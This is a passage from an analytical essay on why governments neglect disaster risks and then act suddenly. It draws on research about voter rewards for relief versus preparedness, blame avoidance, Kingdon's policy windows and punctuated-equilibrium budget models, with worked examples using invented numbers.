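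Fetzer and Garg found a similar imbalance in more recent coverage, although the number of deaths also strongly affects how much foreign media report on a disaster. Slow disasters produce fewer dramatic pictures, which may be one reason governments neglect them.

The relief study is very good evidence that attention affects policy, but it doesn't show that this happens through the availability heuristic, with attention making people misjudge risk. An ambassador can decide to send aid after a storm without estimating the chance of another one, because the victims already need help.

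### Do officials share the public's bias?

Eisensee and Strömberg suggest several ways in which news coverage might lead governments to send disaster relief. Viewers may lobby their representatives, or the news may make people care more about the disaster. Politicians may want good publicity, or may treat a news story as a sign of what the public cares about. All of these could happen without officials misjudging anything.

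The right remedy depends on whether officials share the public's bias. Officials who misjudge risks themselves need better data and methods, but more data will not help much if they judge risks well and give in to public pressure. Kuran and Sunstein propose remedies for both problems, including a public database of scientific information about risks and more protection for civil servants from sudden public demands.

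Officials may share the bias. Tversky and Kahneman saw no reason to believe that stockbrokers, political analysts or research psychologists were less prone to it than anyone else. Professional experience does not always help. Hertwig and colleagues cite research in which doctors made good use of rates they had learned from their own patients, but not of rates they had read as numbers. Emergency planners see far fewer floods than doctors see patients, so they have less experience from which to learn the rates.

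Officials have also made mistakes that closely resemble these biases. The aviation officials who trusted airport screening because there had been no recent hijackings were reasoning like someone who learns only from experience. The Department of Homeland Security's scoring system could give a high score to a target that nobody would ever attack. This looks like probability neglect, although the system's designers may just have been bad at risk analysis.

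Other evidence suggests that officials know how large a risk is but respond to a public that believes it is larger. Germany's Ethics Commission, for example, recommended closing the reactors although it accepted that Fukushima might have changed only how people saw the risk. The experts Slovic studied also agreed with the public about which risks had frightening features, but ranked those risks lower.

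Civil servants may also respond to politicians. Farkas and Kim (2025), in *Bureaucracy and Political Bias*, used FEMA records and computer models of flooding to study whether the agency's officials consider what the president would want. They found that a one-standard-deviation difference in a county's alignment with the president changed officials' decisions about floods by 4 percentage points. Availability cannot explain this, because a county's politics doesn't make its floods easier to remember.

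So far, there is much stronger evidence that memory and fear distort the public's judgement than that they distort the judgement of the officials who write the rules. The most direct test would be to ask the officials who manage a danger to estimate its probability before and after a disaster. Their estimates could then be compared with the public's and with a long historical record, such as a river's flood record, but few studies have done this.

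## Voters' rewards as an explanation

Governments may neglect risks they understand because of how voters reward politicians. If voters are grateful for help after a disaster but indifferent to protection before one, a politician who wants to stay in office will favor spending on relief over prevention. Even an official who knows exactly how likely a flood is may therefore not build a levee.

### Relief wins votes and preparedness does not

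Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested this idea in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* with data on the 3,141 US counties. They compared each county's results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending there in the three years before each election.

Federal records label every payment with a programme code, so Healy and Malhotra could separate relief spending from preparedness spending. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops, grants to families and money for clearing debris. Preparedness included flood-control works, planning for earthquakes and hurricanes, and grants to reduce future damage. They excluded disaster loans, and they left a large firefighting programme out of their main analysis because most of its growth after September 11 was related to terrorism.

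The government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, and the gap grew:

| Federal spending per person in the three years before the election | 1988 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Relief | $5.00 | $68.18 |
| Preparedness | $1.41 | $0.53 |

Healy and Malhotra estimated the effect of relief spending on votes by comparing each county with itself over time and removing any swing that all counties shared. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief.

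Preparedness spending had no measurable effect on votes. The estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect larger than about a sixth of the effect of the same amount of relief spending.

Counties that had voted for the president's party received more relief, about 1.8 percent more for each extra point of support in the previous election. Healy and Malhotra adjusted for this, but if a government sends money to places where its support is already growing, their result will overstate how many votes relief wins. Still, a study of the 2002 Elbe flood in Germany also found that voters rewarded the government's response, by about seven percentage points, according to Washington Monthly's *The Lasting Electoral Effects of Natural Disaster Responses* (2011).

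Healy and Malhotra also found that more damage in a county led to more relief there, but not to measurably more preparedness spending. So for ordinary disasters and federal money, the premise that policy responds holds for relief but looks doubtful for preparedness. As in the gun studies, a nationwide response would not show up in this comparison between counties.

### How much a dollar of preparedness saves

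If preparedness did little good, voters would be right to ignore it. Healy and Malhotra estimated its value in four steps:

1. When a county's preparedness spending over two election cycles was 1 percent higher, its disaster damage in the next cycle was about 0.105 percent lower.
2. Damage across the country averaged $47 billion per cycle, and 0.105 percent of that is about $49.4 million.
3. The government spent about $670 million on preparedness over two cycles, so a 1 percent increase would cost $6.7 million.
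4. Dividing $49.4 million by $6.7 million gives a saving of $7.37 for each dollar.

A levee keeps working after the next election, so they added the savings from later cycles. They assumed that money could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere and that the works lose about 6 percent of their value a year. Together these shrink the saving by a factor of about 1.47 every four years:

$5.00 + $3.39 + $2.30 + … ≈ $15

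The $15 figure is quite uncertain. Given the statistical margin of error alone, the saving could be between about $1.60 and $13 in a single cycle, or roughly $3 to $27 in all.

The calculation may also overstate the saving, because it applies the 0.105 percent to damage in the whole country. Only 35 percent of the county records show any preparedness spending in a given cycle, and a 1 percent increase would add nothing in the rest. If the counties that received money had half the damage, the saving would be about $3.70 in one cycle and $7.70 in all.

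Healy and Malhotra also caution that their figure is an average over projects the government chose to fund, and it probably funded the most urgent ones first. If so, the next dollar would save less than the average dollar did. But the damage figures cover only property and crops, so they leave out any lives saved.

Other estimates are similar. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief for policymakers from the 2035 Initiative, gives a range from experts of $4 to $15 saved per dollar spent, and the states that sued over FEMA's BRIC programme cited about $6. Preparedness probably saves several times what it costs, but people who quote $15 are using the top of the range.

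### Why voters might not reward preparedness

Healy and Malhotra considered five reasons why voters might reward relief and not preparedness, and they had data to test most of them:

| Possible reason | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relief goes to individuals, while preparedness benefits everyone a little | Separate payments to individuals from other spending | Voters rewarded only relief paid to individuals |
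| Voters don't notice preparedness | See whether the largest projects won votes | They did not |
| The credit arrives after the official has left | Look only at projects that began and ended within one presidential term | Still no reward |
| Nobody sees the damage that was avoided | No direct test | Unknown |
| Voters have short horizons | Compare spending in the last year with spending over three years | About the same effect |

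The best-supported finding is that voters reward private benefits more than public ones. Relief paid to individuals accounts for the whole effect on votes, while collective relief, such as clearing debris, had no measurable effect. Voters might also reward preparedness spending if it were paid to them directly, for instance to strengthen a roof, but only 0.4 percent of it went to individuals, which is too little to test this.

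Healy and Malhotra's test of whether visibility matters is weak, because they had no data on news coverage and an expensive project can be almost unknown outside the engineering department. They did find some suggestive evidence that it matters. In the late 1990s FEMA ran a programme called Project Impact, which gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each and involved local businesses and leaders in reducing disaster losses. Between 1996 and 2000, the vote shifted 1.9 points more towards the Democrats, who held the presidency, in those counties than elsewhere. However, the communities may have differed from other places in many ways.

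The test of delayed credit also leaves out the time between finishing a project and the disaster that shows its value. A president can start and finish a levee in one term, but the flood may come thirty years later. In the river town, where the yearly chance of a flood is 1 in 50, a mayor with a four-year term has about an 8 percent chance of seeing a flood test the levee. Even if that happens, residents will see a dry street and have to imagine how deep the water would have been.

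The results show that voters remember money spent two or three years before an election. But whether they support a levee depends on how far ahead they look, and election results provide little evidence of that.

### What people say they want

*Ready When the Big One Comes* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2021) tested whether people value preparedness by asking 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief.

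They also described a river that floods once every ten years and a dam that would reduce the damage from each flood by $20 million. They told some people that the dam would cost $2 million, others $8 million and others $14 million. The dam would save an average of $2 million a year, so even at $14 million it would pay for itself in about seven years, ignoring interest.

People supported preparedness more when they learned that it was effective and less when they learned that it was expensive. These effects were about the same for Democrats and Republicans. Patient people were also more willing to invest in preparedness, which suggests that short time horizons reduce support for it.

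Bechtel and Mannino found that living through a disaster made no clear difference to people's support for preparedness. They measured exposure both by asking people what had happened to them in the past ten years and by checking the disaster records for where they lived. People who expected more disasters in future were not significantly more supportive either. These results are some evidence against the idea that vivid memories drive demand for protection, although a surge in demand that lasted only a year or two would be hard to detect with a ten-year measure.

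Bechtel and Mannino set out to explain why voters oppose preparedness, but Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, interpreted the same answers as support for it. The median respondent gave 48 percent of the $100 million to preparedness, a far larger share than the government does, and more than 60 percent of respondents favoured the dam.

In a 2022 study, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor told people how much their state spent on preparedness and relief, along with the national average and the state's past losses. On average, people thought their state should spend about six times as much on both. People can say this in a survey without having to pay for it, and raising both sixfold would not change the balance between them. But the researchers also surveyed state legislators, who wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief. According to the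 2035 Initiative, legislators respond to what they think voters want but remain more willing to spend on relief.

Gilens and colleagues ran the most thorough survey, of 2,932 Americans in 2021, with a smaller follow-up in 2023. They reminded people that more spending might mean higher taxes. Sixty-nine percent said prevention should come first, and 20 percent said relief. Prevention also had majority support among Trump voters and among people who distrusted the government.

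People may say they favour prevention because it sounds responsible. To check for this, researchers asked respondents what came to mind about disaster spending before mentioning prevention. Thirty percent mentioned prevention and 33 percent mentioned relief. Those who mentioned prevention were also more likely to support it later in the survey, which suggests that the survey hadn't simply given them the idea.

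Everyone then rated four versions of an imaginary governor running for re-election. The governor had either raised spending or refused to, on either prevention or relief, and had funded any increase with higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Raising prevention spending won the governor 3.3 times as much support as raising relief spending did.

### How stated support and votes can both be right

These results seem to contradict the election results, but Gilens and colleagues told the people they surveyed exactly what the governor had done. In a real election, few voters know whether the president paid for a flood-control project in their county, but farmers know whether they received a cheque for a lost crop.

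A made-up example shows how much more a president's party could gain from relief than from preparedness. Suppose 2 percent of a county's voters receive relief and one in five of them switches to the president's party as a result. The party gains 0.4 percentage points. Now suppose 69 percent of voters want the president to spend more on preparedness, but only one in a hundred of them hears about a new project, and one in twenty of those who hear about it switches. The party gains about 0.03 points, which is too little for any study of county elections to detect.

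If this is right, voters should support preparedness when they vote on it directly. Gilens and colleagues searched for state ballot measures from 1990 to 2022 that were only about preparing for natural disasters. Legislatures had put eleven of these to voters at general elections, and voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of all measures that legislatures put to voters at general elections. With so few cases, one more defeat would have erased the difference. Some of the votes also came soon after a disaster, so politicians may have timed them for when voters were more likely to approve.

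In 2006, 64 percent of California voters approved Proposition 1E, which raised $4.1 billion for flood control. Healy and Malhotra note that experts had called the state's levees a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, months before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, but large-scale action came only after the hurricane. Supporters of the measure mentioned Katrina in their official argument to voters. The measure won 67 percent of the vote in Los Angeles County, which most of the money would not directly help, so voters there were presumably not thinking only of themselves.

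Concern can also be strong but brief. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent named flood protection as their top concern. The difference between the questions exaggerates the fall, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

People who support preparedness in general may also oppose a particular project. Kerr County's residents might well have said in a survey that they favoured flood preparedness, but some of them objected to the sirens. The ballot measures show that this does not always happen. The surveys make it unlikely that voters are indifferent to preparedness, but they do not show that a politician can win votes with it. Voters would also have to find out about it and credit the right person.

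### How a disaster informs rational voters

Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2018) show in *Learning about Voter Rationality* that voters can be rational when they punish politicians after a natural disaster. A hurricane, for example, lets voters see how well the governor prepared. Many researchers have treated such punishment as a sign that voters are irrational, because no governor causes a hurricane.

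Suppose voters think their governor has a 60 percent chance of being competent and the challenger has a 50 percent chance. Without a hurricane, they learn nothing new and re-elect the governor. A hurricane reveals whether the state was ready, so the 40 percent of governors who are not competent lose. Hurricanes therefore hurt governors on average, even though voters don't blame them for the weather. If voters had initially preferred the challenger, a hurricane could have helped the governor instead.

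Voters who demand better preparation after a hurricane may have learned something about their government, even if they know no more about hurricanes than before. This possibility weakens the premise that attention best explains the government's response, and it helps explain why governments neglect known risks. If voters can judge preparation only when a disaster strikes, a governor who expects none during their term has little to gain from preparing.

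### Why rational voters might punish prevention

*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models fully rational voters who know that the government spends too little on prevention, re-elect it anyway, and would punish a politician who spent more. This result depends on voters not knowing politicians' motives, which gives them reason to worry that a politician who asks for prevention money will waste or steal it.

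A much simpler example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 80 of every 100 mayors are honest and 20 are corrupt. An honest mayor could spend $10 million on a levee that prevents $15 million of damage. A corrupt mayor would give the contract to friends, whose levee would prevent only $3 million of damage. Voters can see how much the mayor spends, but they can't tell a good levee from a bad one until it floods.

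1. Voters remove any mayor who builds a levee.
2. The 80 honest mayors want to keep their jobs more than they want a levee, so they do not build one. Fifteen of the corrupt mayors make the same choice, and the other five take the money and lose office.
3. Every mayor who builds a levee is therefore corrupt. Voters are right to remove them, because an unknown challenger has an 80 percent chance of being honest.
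4. Of the 95 mayors who build nothing, 80 are honest, which is about 84 percent. Voters are right to re-elect them, because they are slightly better than the average challenger.

Ninety-five percent of mayors win re-election, although everyone knows that a levee would be worth building if the mayor were honest. Voters would be unable to tell an honest mayor who built one from a mayor who was stealing.

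The suspicion is self-perpetuating. If voters in the same town re-elected mayors who built levees, all 100 mayors might build one. The average levee would then prevent $12.6 million of damage and cost $10 million, so the town would be better off even with some corruption. Having an independent engineer certify the work might bring about this outcome. Giving voters more information about floods would not, because they already know the levee is worthwhile.

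Relief is much easier to check than prevention, since a family knows whether its money has arrived. Ashworth and colleagues mention a 2014 model by Gailmard and Patty in which rational voters may reward politicians who neglect prevention but provide relief.

Some of the survey evidence counts against this explanation. The people Gilens and colleagues surveyed rewarded a governor who spent more on prevention, although the model predicts that they would punish one. They also did not find the risk of corruption an especially good reason to prefer relief. But the survey described the governor's spending as prevention, while real voters have to decide whether to believe that. The model may fit the United States as a whole less well than it fits places where people have good reason to expect corruption.

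### Visible and hidden counterterrorism

Voters can see some kinds of protection much more easily than others. *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita 2007) models a government that can spend money on two kinds of counterterrorism. Visible measures, such as airport screening, work against one type of attack, while hidden measures, such as infiltrating terrorist groups, work against all types. Terrorists can respond by switching to a different type of attack, and the government's goals differ somewhat from the voters'.

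The numbers in this example are also invented. A group plans one attack a year, on either a plane or a crowded street, and either would succeed half the time if nobody tried to stop it. A successful attack on a plane kills 400 people and one on a street kills 200. Each $1 billion of screening lowers the chance of success against a plane by ten percentage points. Each $1 billion of intelligence work stops a tenth of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, on either target. The group chooses the target where it expects to kill more people.

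| How the government spends $4 billion | Expected deaths from attacking a plane | Expected deaths from attacking a street | Expected deaths after the group chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on screening | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| $2.5 billion on screening, $1.5 billion on intelligence | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| All on intelligence | 120 | 60 | 120 |

The mixed plan is the best, but suppose the government would rather spend the money on a project in a minister's district. Voters can insist on $2.5 billion of screening because they can see it, but not on the intelligence work, so the government spends the other $1.5 billion on its project. Expected deaths rise from 85 to 100.

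Demanding more screening would not help voters. With $2.5 billion spent on screening and nothing on intelligence work, planes and streets are equally attractive targets. Any further screening leads the group to attack the street instead, where it expects to kill 100 people however safe the airports are.

An attack on a street would succeed 50 percent of the time without the intelligence work and 42.5 percent of the time with it. A successful attack therefore gives voters little evidence about whether the government did that work, so rational voters have to judge the government mostly by what they can see it do.

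A government can therefore do too much of one thing and too little of another to address the same risk. This fits the US security budget reasonably well, since Mueller and Stewart found the FBI's work easier to justify than full-body scanners. But domestic intelligence received about a fifth of the extra money after September 11, so the government did not ignore measures that voters couldn't see. Voters may also have rewarded politicians for promising intelligence agencies more money, even without being able to see how the agencies used it.

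Electoral pressure can do harm even when the government wants what voters want. *Terrorism Prevention and Electoral Accountability* models a case in which preventing terrorism requires the cooperation of a minority community. When voters care more about terrorism, the government steps up the measures it controls directly, the community cooperates less, and security may get worse.

### Avoiding blame

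Officials may care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit. *A Policy Maker's Dilemma*, a study of decisions about terrorism, argues that policymakers should consider how likely each attack is, but may instead be influenced by the blame they expect if they fail to prevent one.

Blame can produce a sudden change in policy although the risk stays the same and officials judge it correctly. Suppose the river town's mayor would lose 5 percentage points of the vote if the town flooded for the first time in living memory, since few people would have expected a levee. After one flood, the mayor has no such excuse and would lose 40 points if the town flooded again. The chance of a flood during a four-year term is 8 percent in both cases, and the tax to pay for a levee would cost the mayor 1 point:

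| | Votes the mayor expects to lose without a levee | Votes lost by building one |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first flood | 8% × 5 = 0.4 points | 1 point |
| After the first flood | 8% × 40 = 3.2 points | 1 point |

The mayor does nothing before the flood and builds the levee after it. This change doesn't require the mayor to believe that another flood has become more likely. Voters' attention still matters, because the mayor would not lose 40 points if they had forgotten the first flood.

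Blame avoidance predicts that officials will guard against a repeat of the last disaster before they turn to equally large dangers that have not yet embarrassed anyone. It also predicts that they will prefer measures they can point to afterwards. They will be reluctant to repeal a safeguard openly, as the TSA was with its shoe rule, because anyone who repeals it will be blamed if something then goes wrong. It is safer for them to let a programme shrink quietly, as happened with the air marshal programme before 2001.

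The kind of blame an agency receives also affects what it does. FEMA officials told Healy and Malhotra that the agency had turned towards relief partly because of criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew. Critics had complained that it failed to help the victims but had said much less about its failure to reduce the damage beforehand, so an agency that wanted to avoid the same criticism would improve its relief work.

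Hurricane Katrina suggests that voters' blame can outweigh their gratitude. The federal government paid more than $94.8 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast, and the president's party still suffered heavy losses in the elections of 2006 and 2008. The war in Iraq and the financial crisis were major causes of those losses, but Healy and Malhotra think news coverage of the bungled early response may have settled voters' opinion of the government before most of the money arrived.

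Blame avoidance is hard to test as an explanation because it can fit almost any decision. An official might build a levee to avoid blame for a flood, or refuse to build it to avoid blame for a tax. To test the explanation, a researcher would have to measure beforehand whom voters would blame and for what, and then see whether officials' decisions matched. The researcher could also compare officials who are about to face an election with those who are about to retire. If the retiring officials reacted to a disaster just as strongly, fear of voters would not explain the reaction very well.

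## Crowded agendas and prepared interest groups as an explanation

A government can also neglect a danger because it is busy, even when it understands the danger and voters want it to act. Suppose the river town's council has 20 problems that need a decision and enough time to work properly on two a year. Even if it takes them in turn, it will reach each one only once every ten years. If the building code ought to become 1 percent stricter every year, the council will leave it alone for nine years and then tighten it by about 10 percent. Anyone who looked only at the code would see neglect followed by a burst of activity, although every councillor knew all along what the code should be.

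Councils work on whatever problem seems most pressing rather than taking problems in turn. A flood makes flood defence the most pressing problem, so it determines when the council acts, even if nobody has changed their mind about how likely the next flood is.

John Kingdon used the scarcity of attention to explain which proposals governments adopt. Two other political scientists, Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, used it to explain why policy changes in jumps.

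### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon studied the US federal government and rejected the orderly account in which officials notice a problem, civil servants work out the options, and politicians choose the best one. As Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis*, he thought these activities go on separately, like three streams, and can happen in any order:

- **Problems.** Officials could attend to a great many problems but take only a few seriously. Their attention moves abruptly from one to another, sometimes because of a focusing event.
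- **Proposals.** Academics, congressional staff, budget officials and interest groups develop proposals over years. They pass them around and revise them until they seem workable, affordable and acceptable to other specialists. Kingdon called this "softening".
- **Politics.** Politicians become more or less willing to act as the national mood shifts, as interest groups press them, or as elections replace them.

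When the three come together, they open a policy window, a short period in which a government can adopt a proposal it previously could not. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe these windows as often fleeting, and most close before anyone uses them.

Kingdon thought that even a major event may not hold officials' attention unless it confirms a worry "already in the back of people's minds". Attention is also more likely to last if officials know a solution exists, which may be one reason earthquakes changed more American laws than hurricanes did.

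By 2017, Kerr County had identified a problem and had a proposal for a warning system, but political conditions did not favor it. The flood of July 2025 changed those conditions and very little else. A crowded agenda is a poor explanation for the county's delay, because the commissioners repeatedly discussed the warning system at their meetings. It better explains the state's role in the delay, because the state had to choose among many places asking for the same money.

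### Why post-disaster laws are often old proposals

Public attention may last for weeks or months, while a workable proposal takes years to develop. A government that wants to act before attention fades therefore has to choose mostly from existing proposals. After September 11, for example, many ideas for aviation security were already "on the shelf", as Birkland and colleagues put it.

Many of these proposals began as answers to some other problem. Kingdon borrowed this point from a 1972 model of how organisations make decisions, in which people with a favourite solution look for a problem to attach it to. He wrote that "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". He called the most effective of these advocates *policy entrepreneurs*, who may be legislators, officials or leaders of interest groups. Birkland and colleagues point out that policy entrepreneurs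 want the government to adopt the solution they already favour, and do not search for the one that best matches the disaster.

A law passed after a disaster may have little to do with what went wrong. Before September 11, people had already urged the government to strengthen cockpit doors, which would have made the hijackings much harder, and to improve passenger screening, which would probably have changed nothing. We therefore can't judge how well a proposal fitted the attacks by whether it predated them.

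A measure can also be worth adopting even if it does little to prevent disasters like the one that prompted it. For example, background checks might be worthwhile if they prevented ordinary gun deaths but not mass shootings.

Old proposals have an advantage because specialists have had time to find their mistakes. Hemesath (2025) writes in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* that when a focusing event opens a policy window and nobody has a worked-out proposal, policymakers turn to "ad-hoc solutions". One example is the precautionary principle, which roughly means guarding against a serious harm before the evidence is settled. The ban on curbside check-in after September 11, which the FAA lifted within weeks, may have been such a measure. An old proposal could easily be better than a hastily written new one, even if it fits the problem imperfectly.

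Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, contrast Kingdon's view that ideas evolve slowly with Baumgartner and Jones's view that radical change can happen quickly, without years of softening, if a different part of government takes up the problem. A committee with no stake in the existing policy may be happy to throw it out, while one that helped write it will want to adjust it.

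If Kingdon is right, the Oil Pollution Act was typical, and attention generally explains the timing of government action better than its content. This weakens the conclusion that policy followed attention rather than risk, because some of the old proposals may have been careful responses to the risk, even if they were adopted only once it got attention.

### How a threshold produces sudden change

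Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, start from the fact that changing a policy takes effort. Officials have to notice a problem, gather information and reach agreement with people who can block them. They do nothing about a small problem because acting is not worth the effort, and the unaddressed problem adds to the pressure for change later. Policy therefore stays stable for long periods and then changes in short bursts, a pattern Jones and Baumgartner call *punctuated equilibrium*.

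In a simplified example, more people move onto the river town's floodplain each year, so the need for stricter flood rules grows by 2 units a year. The council acts only when the pressure on it reaches 10 units. Without a disaster, the pressure equals the unmet need, so the council does nothing for four years and makes the whole change in the fifth. If a flood in the third year causes alarm that adds 4 units of pressure to the 6 units of unmet need, the total reaches 10 and the council acts two years earlier.

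| Year | Total need | Total change in policy without a flood | Total change in policy with a flood in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In this example, the alarm does more good than harm. A small flood in the third year is followed by a very large reform, which goes 4 units further than the town needs that year. A reporter who arrived then might well call it an overreaction, but the town needs all of it by the fifth year. Without the flood, the rules would have kept falling behind, and by the fourth year they would have been 8 units too weak.

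A threshold matters even when the need isn't growing. If the risk is steady and the need stays at 6 units, the council won't act until a flood adds at least 4 and brings the pressure to at least 10. This pattern of neglect and sudden action, which people complain about, can happen even when everyone judges the risk correctly.

Thresholds can also keep a policy in place after attention has faded, because repealing a rule takes effort too. An official who privately thinks a security measure is useless may have more urgent things to do than fight to repeal it. This fits the TSA's shoe rule fairly well, but it doesn't explain why homeland security spending continued to rise after 2005, since a threshold should have held spending roughly steady.

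Jones and Baumgartner tested the idea with a computer model that ran for a million periods. In each period the model drew a random signal representing new information about the world. If the signal and the unmet pressure from earlier periods together exceeded a threshold, the simulated government responded in full. Otherwise it responded only partly or not at all, and the rest of the signal carried over to the next period. Signals in the opposite direction could cancel this build-up, much as a real problem can go away without government action.

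The signals followed a bell curve, so most were moderate and extreme ones were very rare. With the threshold in place, most responses were tiny and a few were enormous. When Jones and Baumgartner removed the threshold, the responses followed the same bell curve as the signals.

### What budget changes look like

Changes in actual budgets have a similar distribution. Jones and Baumgartner looked at yearly changes in US federal budget authority from 1947 to 2003, by spending category and adjusted for inflation. The typical programme grew by about 4 percent a year. Compared with a bell curve, far more of the changes were close to that figure, and far more were huge increases or cuts. Other researchers have found similar patterns in American cities, British and German national budgets, Danish local government and Texas school districts.

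Statisticians measure this kind of shape with *kurtosis*, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are more common. Lecture slides by Baumgartner give a kurtosis of 66 for changes in US defence spending and 40 for changes in domestic spending. According to the slides, changes in federal spending also depart from a bell curve much more than daily changes in the Dow Jones share index do, although yearly budgets and daily prices are not very comparable.

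The shape counts against the idea that officials weigh all the evidence each year and adjust a little. Many separate influences, added together with similar weights, tend to produce a bell curve even if each influence is erratic. Jones and Baumgartner added five sets of random numbers, each far from bell-shaped, and the sum had a kurtosis of 2.94, close to the normal curve's 3.

If thresholds cause the jumps, decisions that are harder to make should be jumpier. A member of parliament can ask a question without anyone's agreement, but passing a budget requires many people to agree. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, compared several stages of policymaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark, and found more of this resistance to change, or "friction", at later stages in all three countries. Jones and Baumgartner, in *Punctuated-Equilibrium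 Theory*, attribute most of the pattern in what governments do to this kind of friction.

### Other reasons budgets might jump

Budgets could have this shape for several reasons that have nothing to do with thresholds.

One is that Jones and Baumgartner pooled many programmes, because no single programme has a long enough record to show the shape of the distribution clearly. Suppose the annual budget changes in each programme follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 5 percent in 90 programmes and 50 percent in another 10. The pooled changes have a kurtosis of about 25. A researcher might conclude that the government alternates between neglect and panic, when it merely runs some programmes with steady budgets and some with volatile ones.

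Large percentage increases can also come from small programmes. A budget that rises from $1 million to $5 million grows by 400 percent but would hardly show in the national accounts.

Sudden changes in spending may reflect sudden changes in the world. Spending on reconstruction should rise sharply after a major hurricane, and defence spending should rise at the start of a war. Jones and Baumgartner reply that outside events can explain any particular jump but not the whole pattern, because many different influences would average out. That seems right for a programme with many influences of similar importance, but spending on hurricane reconstruction depends mostly on hurricanes.

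Some researchers have gone further and argued that budget changes follow a power law, a precise mathematical pattern in which very large changes are much more common than under a bell curve. According to a letter summarised by Poliscidata, people often infer this from the look of a graph, and a formal test in the letter challenged the claim for public budgets. Even if budget changes don't follow a power law, extreme changes can still be far more common than a bell curve would predict.

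The most important alternative explanation is that officials misjudge the risk. In another simulation, Jones and Baumgartner gave one of their five sets of numbers a weight of 80 percent and each of the others 5 percent. The kurtosis rose from about 3 to 5.65, even though the simulation had no threshold. Officials do something similar when they judge a danger by a single sign and ignore the rest until something forces them to reconsider. Jones and Baumgartner give the example of the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Policymakers had plenty of information about problems there but treated the subject as irrelevant until photographs appeared.

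The distribution of budget changes therefore cannot show whether officials are busy or mistaken. Jones and Baumgartner think both matter. Their threshold model produced a lower peak and fewer extreme changes than real budgets have. They suspect this is because it left out the limits of human attention and people's tendency to join a movement that is already winning.

*The Politics of Information* (2015), quoted in Hudson's *Cognitive Limitations*, denies that governments' lurches from neglect to action are "errors in judgment" and calls them basic features of how people decide. Nobody can watch everything at once, but a council that overlooks a risk of $20 million a year leaves its residents just as exposed whether or not we call the oversight an error.

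### How organised groups prepare

Campaigners now learn to apply Kingdon's theory. The Evaluation Exchange's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process* describes advocates who write a proposal first and attach it to a suitable problem when one appears. The Commons Library's *Resources Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* advises activists to keep a proposal ready, and warns that research to define a problem is less likely to succeed unless someone also advocates a remedy.

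Preparation takes staff and money, so the groups that are ready when a chance to change policy arises are not necessarily those with the most at stake. A builders' association can keep a draft bill ready for ten years, while families who lose their homes in a flood usually have to organise from nothing as they look for somewhere to live.

Groups also compete to explain what caused the disaster. After a flood in the river town, builders might blame the operator of a dam upstream, conservationists might blame houses on the floodplain, and an engineering firm might blame the lack of a levee. Each explanation implies a different remedy, and each group probably held its view before the flood. The explanations could all be partly right, which makes it hard for the council to dismiss any of them.

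An opening can even help people who oppose the remedy the event seems to suggest. Fossil-fuel companies appear to have used Chernobyl to oppose nuclear reactors in general, not just unsafe ones, and Republican-controlled legislatures loosened gun laws after mass shootings.

Groups happy with the existing policy may try to close the window for changing it. Green-Pedersen and Wolfe's *The Institutionalization of Attention in the US and Denmark* describes how the American oil industry promoted a rival account of climate change that drew political attention away from it. Danish farming organisations fought just as hard against environmental rules in the 1980s but largely lost, because political parties had taken up the environment so strongly.

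Green-Pedersen and Wolfe think the two political systems help explain the difference. In the United States, a group that fails in Congress can try the president, the courts or the states, so new problems get attention quickly. But other problems compete intensely for that attention, so it is harder to keep. Danish parties are slower to take up a problem, but once it is part of their usual disagreements, they tend to stay with it. The same disaster might therefore create an opportunity for action sooner in the United States but get more lasting attention in Denmark.

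When a bill looks certain to pass, people who did not start it want to add to it. American legislators can attach their own favourite measures to bills already moving through Congress, so the final law may cover much more than the disaster and the backlog of unmet need. The response could therefore be disproportionate even if every official judged the risk correctly.

However, policy entrepreneurs cannot create an opening whenever they like. Kingdon compared them to "surfers waiting for the big wave".

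### Recognising a window before the law passes

A serious weakness of Kingdon's theory is that researchers often identify policy windows only afterwards. Once a law has passed, they can easily find a problem, a proposal and some willing politicians, since every law needs all three. If no law passed, they can always say that the politics were not ready.

Kingdon's theory is popular but has rarely been applied carefully. Cairney and Jones cite a review which found that only 311 of 1,933 publications referring to Kingdon since 2000 applied his theory, mostly superficially. They then examined 41 studies that should have been among the best and found that few connected the theory carefully to other research. Cairney and Zahariadis worry that Kingdon's metaphor is so flexible that researchers struggle to say exactly what its parts mean or what each one causes.

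To test the theory, a researcher would have to record the conditions before knowing the outcome. For each hazard in each state, the researcher might record whether a costed proposal existed, whether a senior legislator supported it, and whether the governing party was sympathetic. If the theory is right, disasters should lead to new laws much more often where all three conditions were met. The researcher would also have to count the policy windows that nobody used.

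### Telling a crowded agenda from misjudged risk

Better information would help officials who misjudge a risk, but officials who know about the risk and lack the time to address it need a standing agency or a rule that requires them to review each hazard every few years.

The two explanations also lead to different predictions:

| | If the agenda is crowded | If officials misjudge the risk |
|---|---|---|
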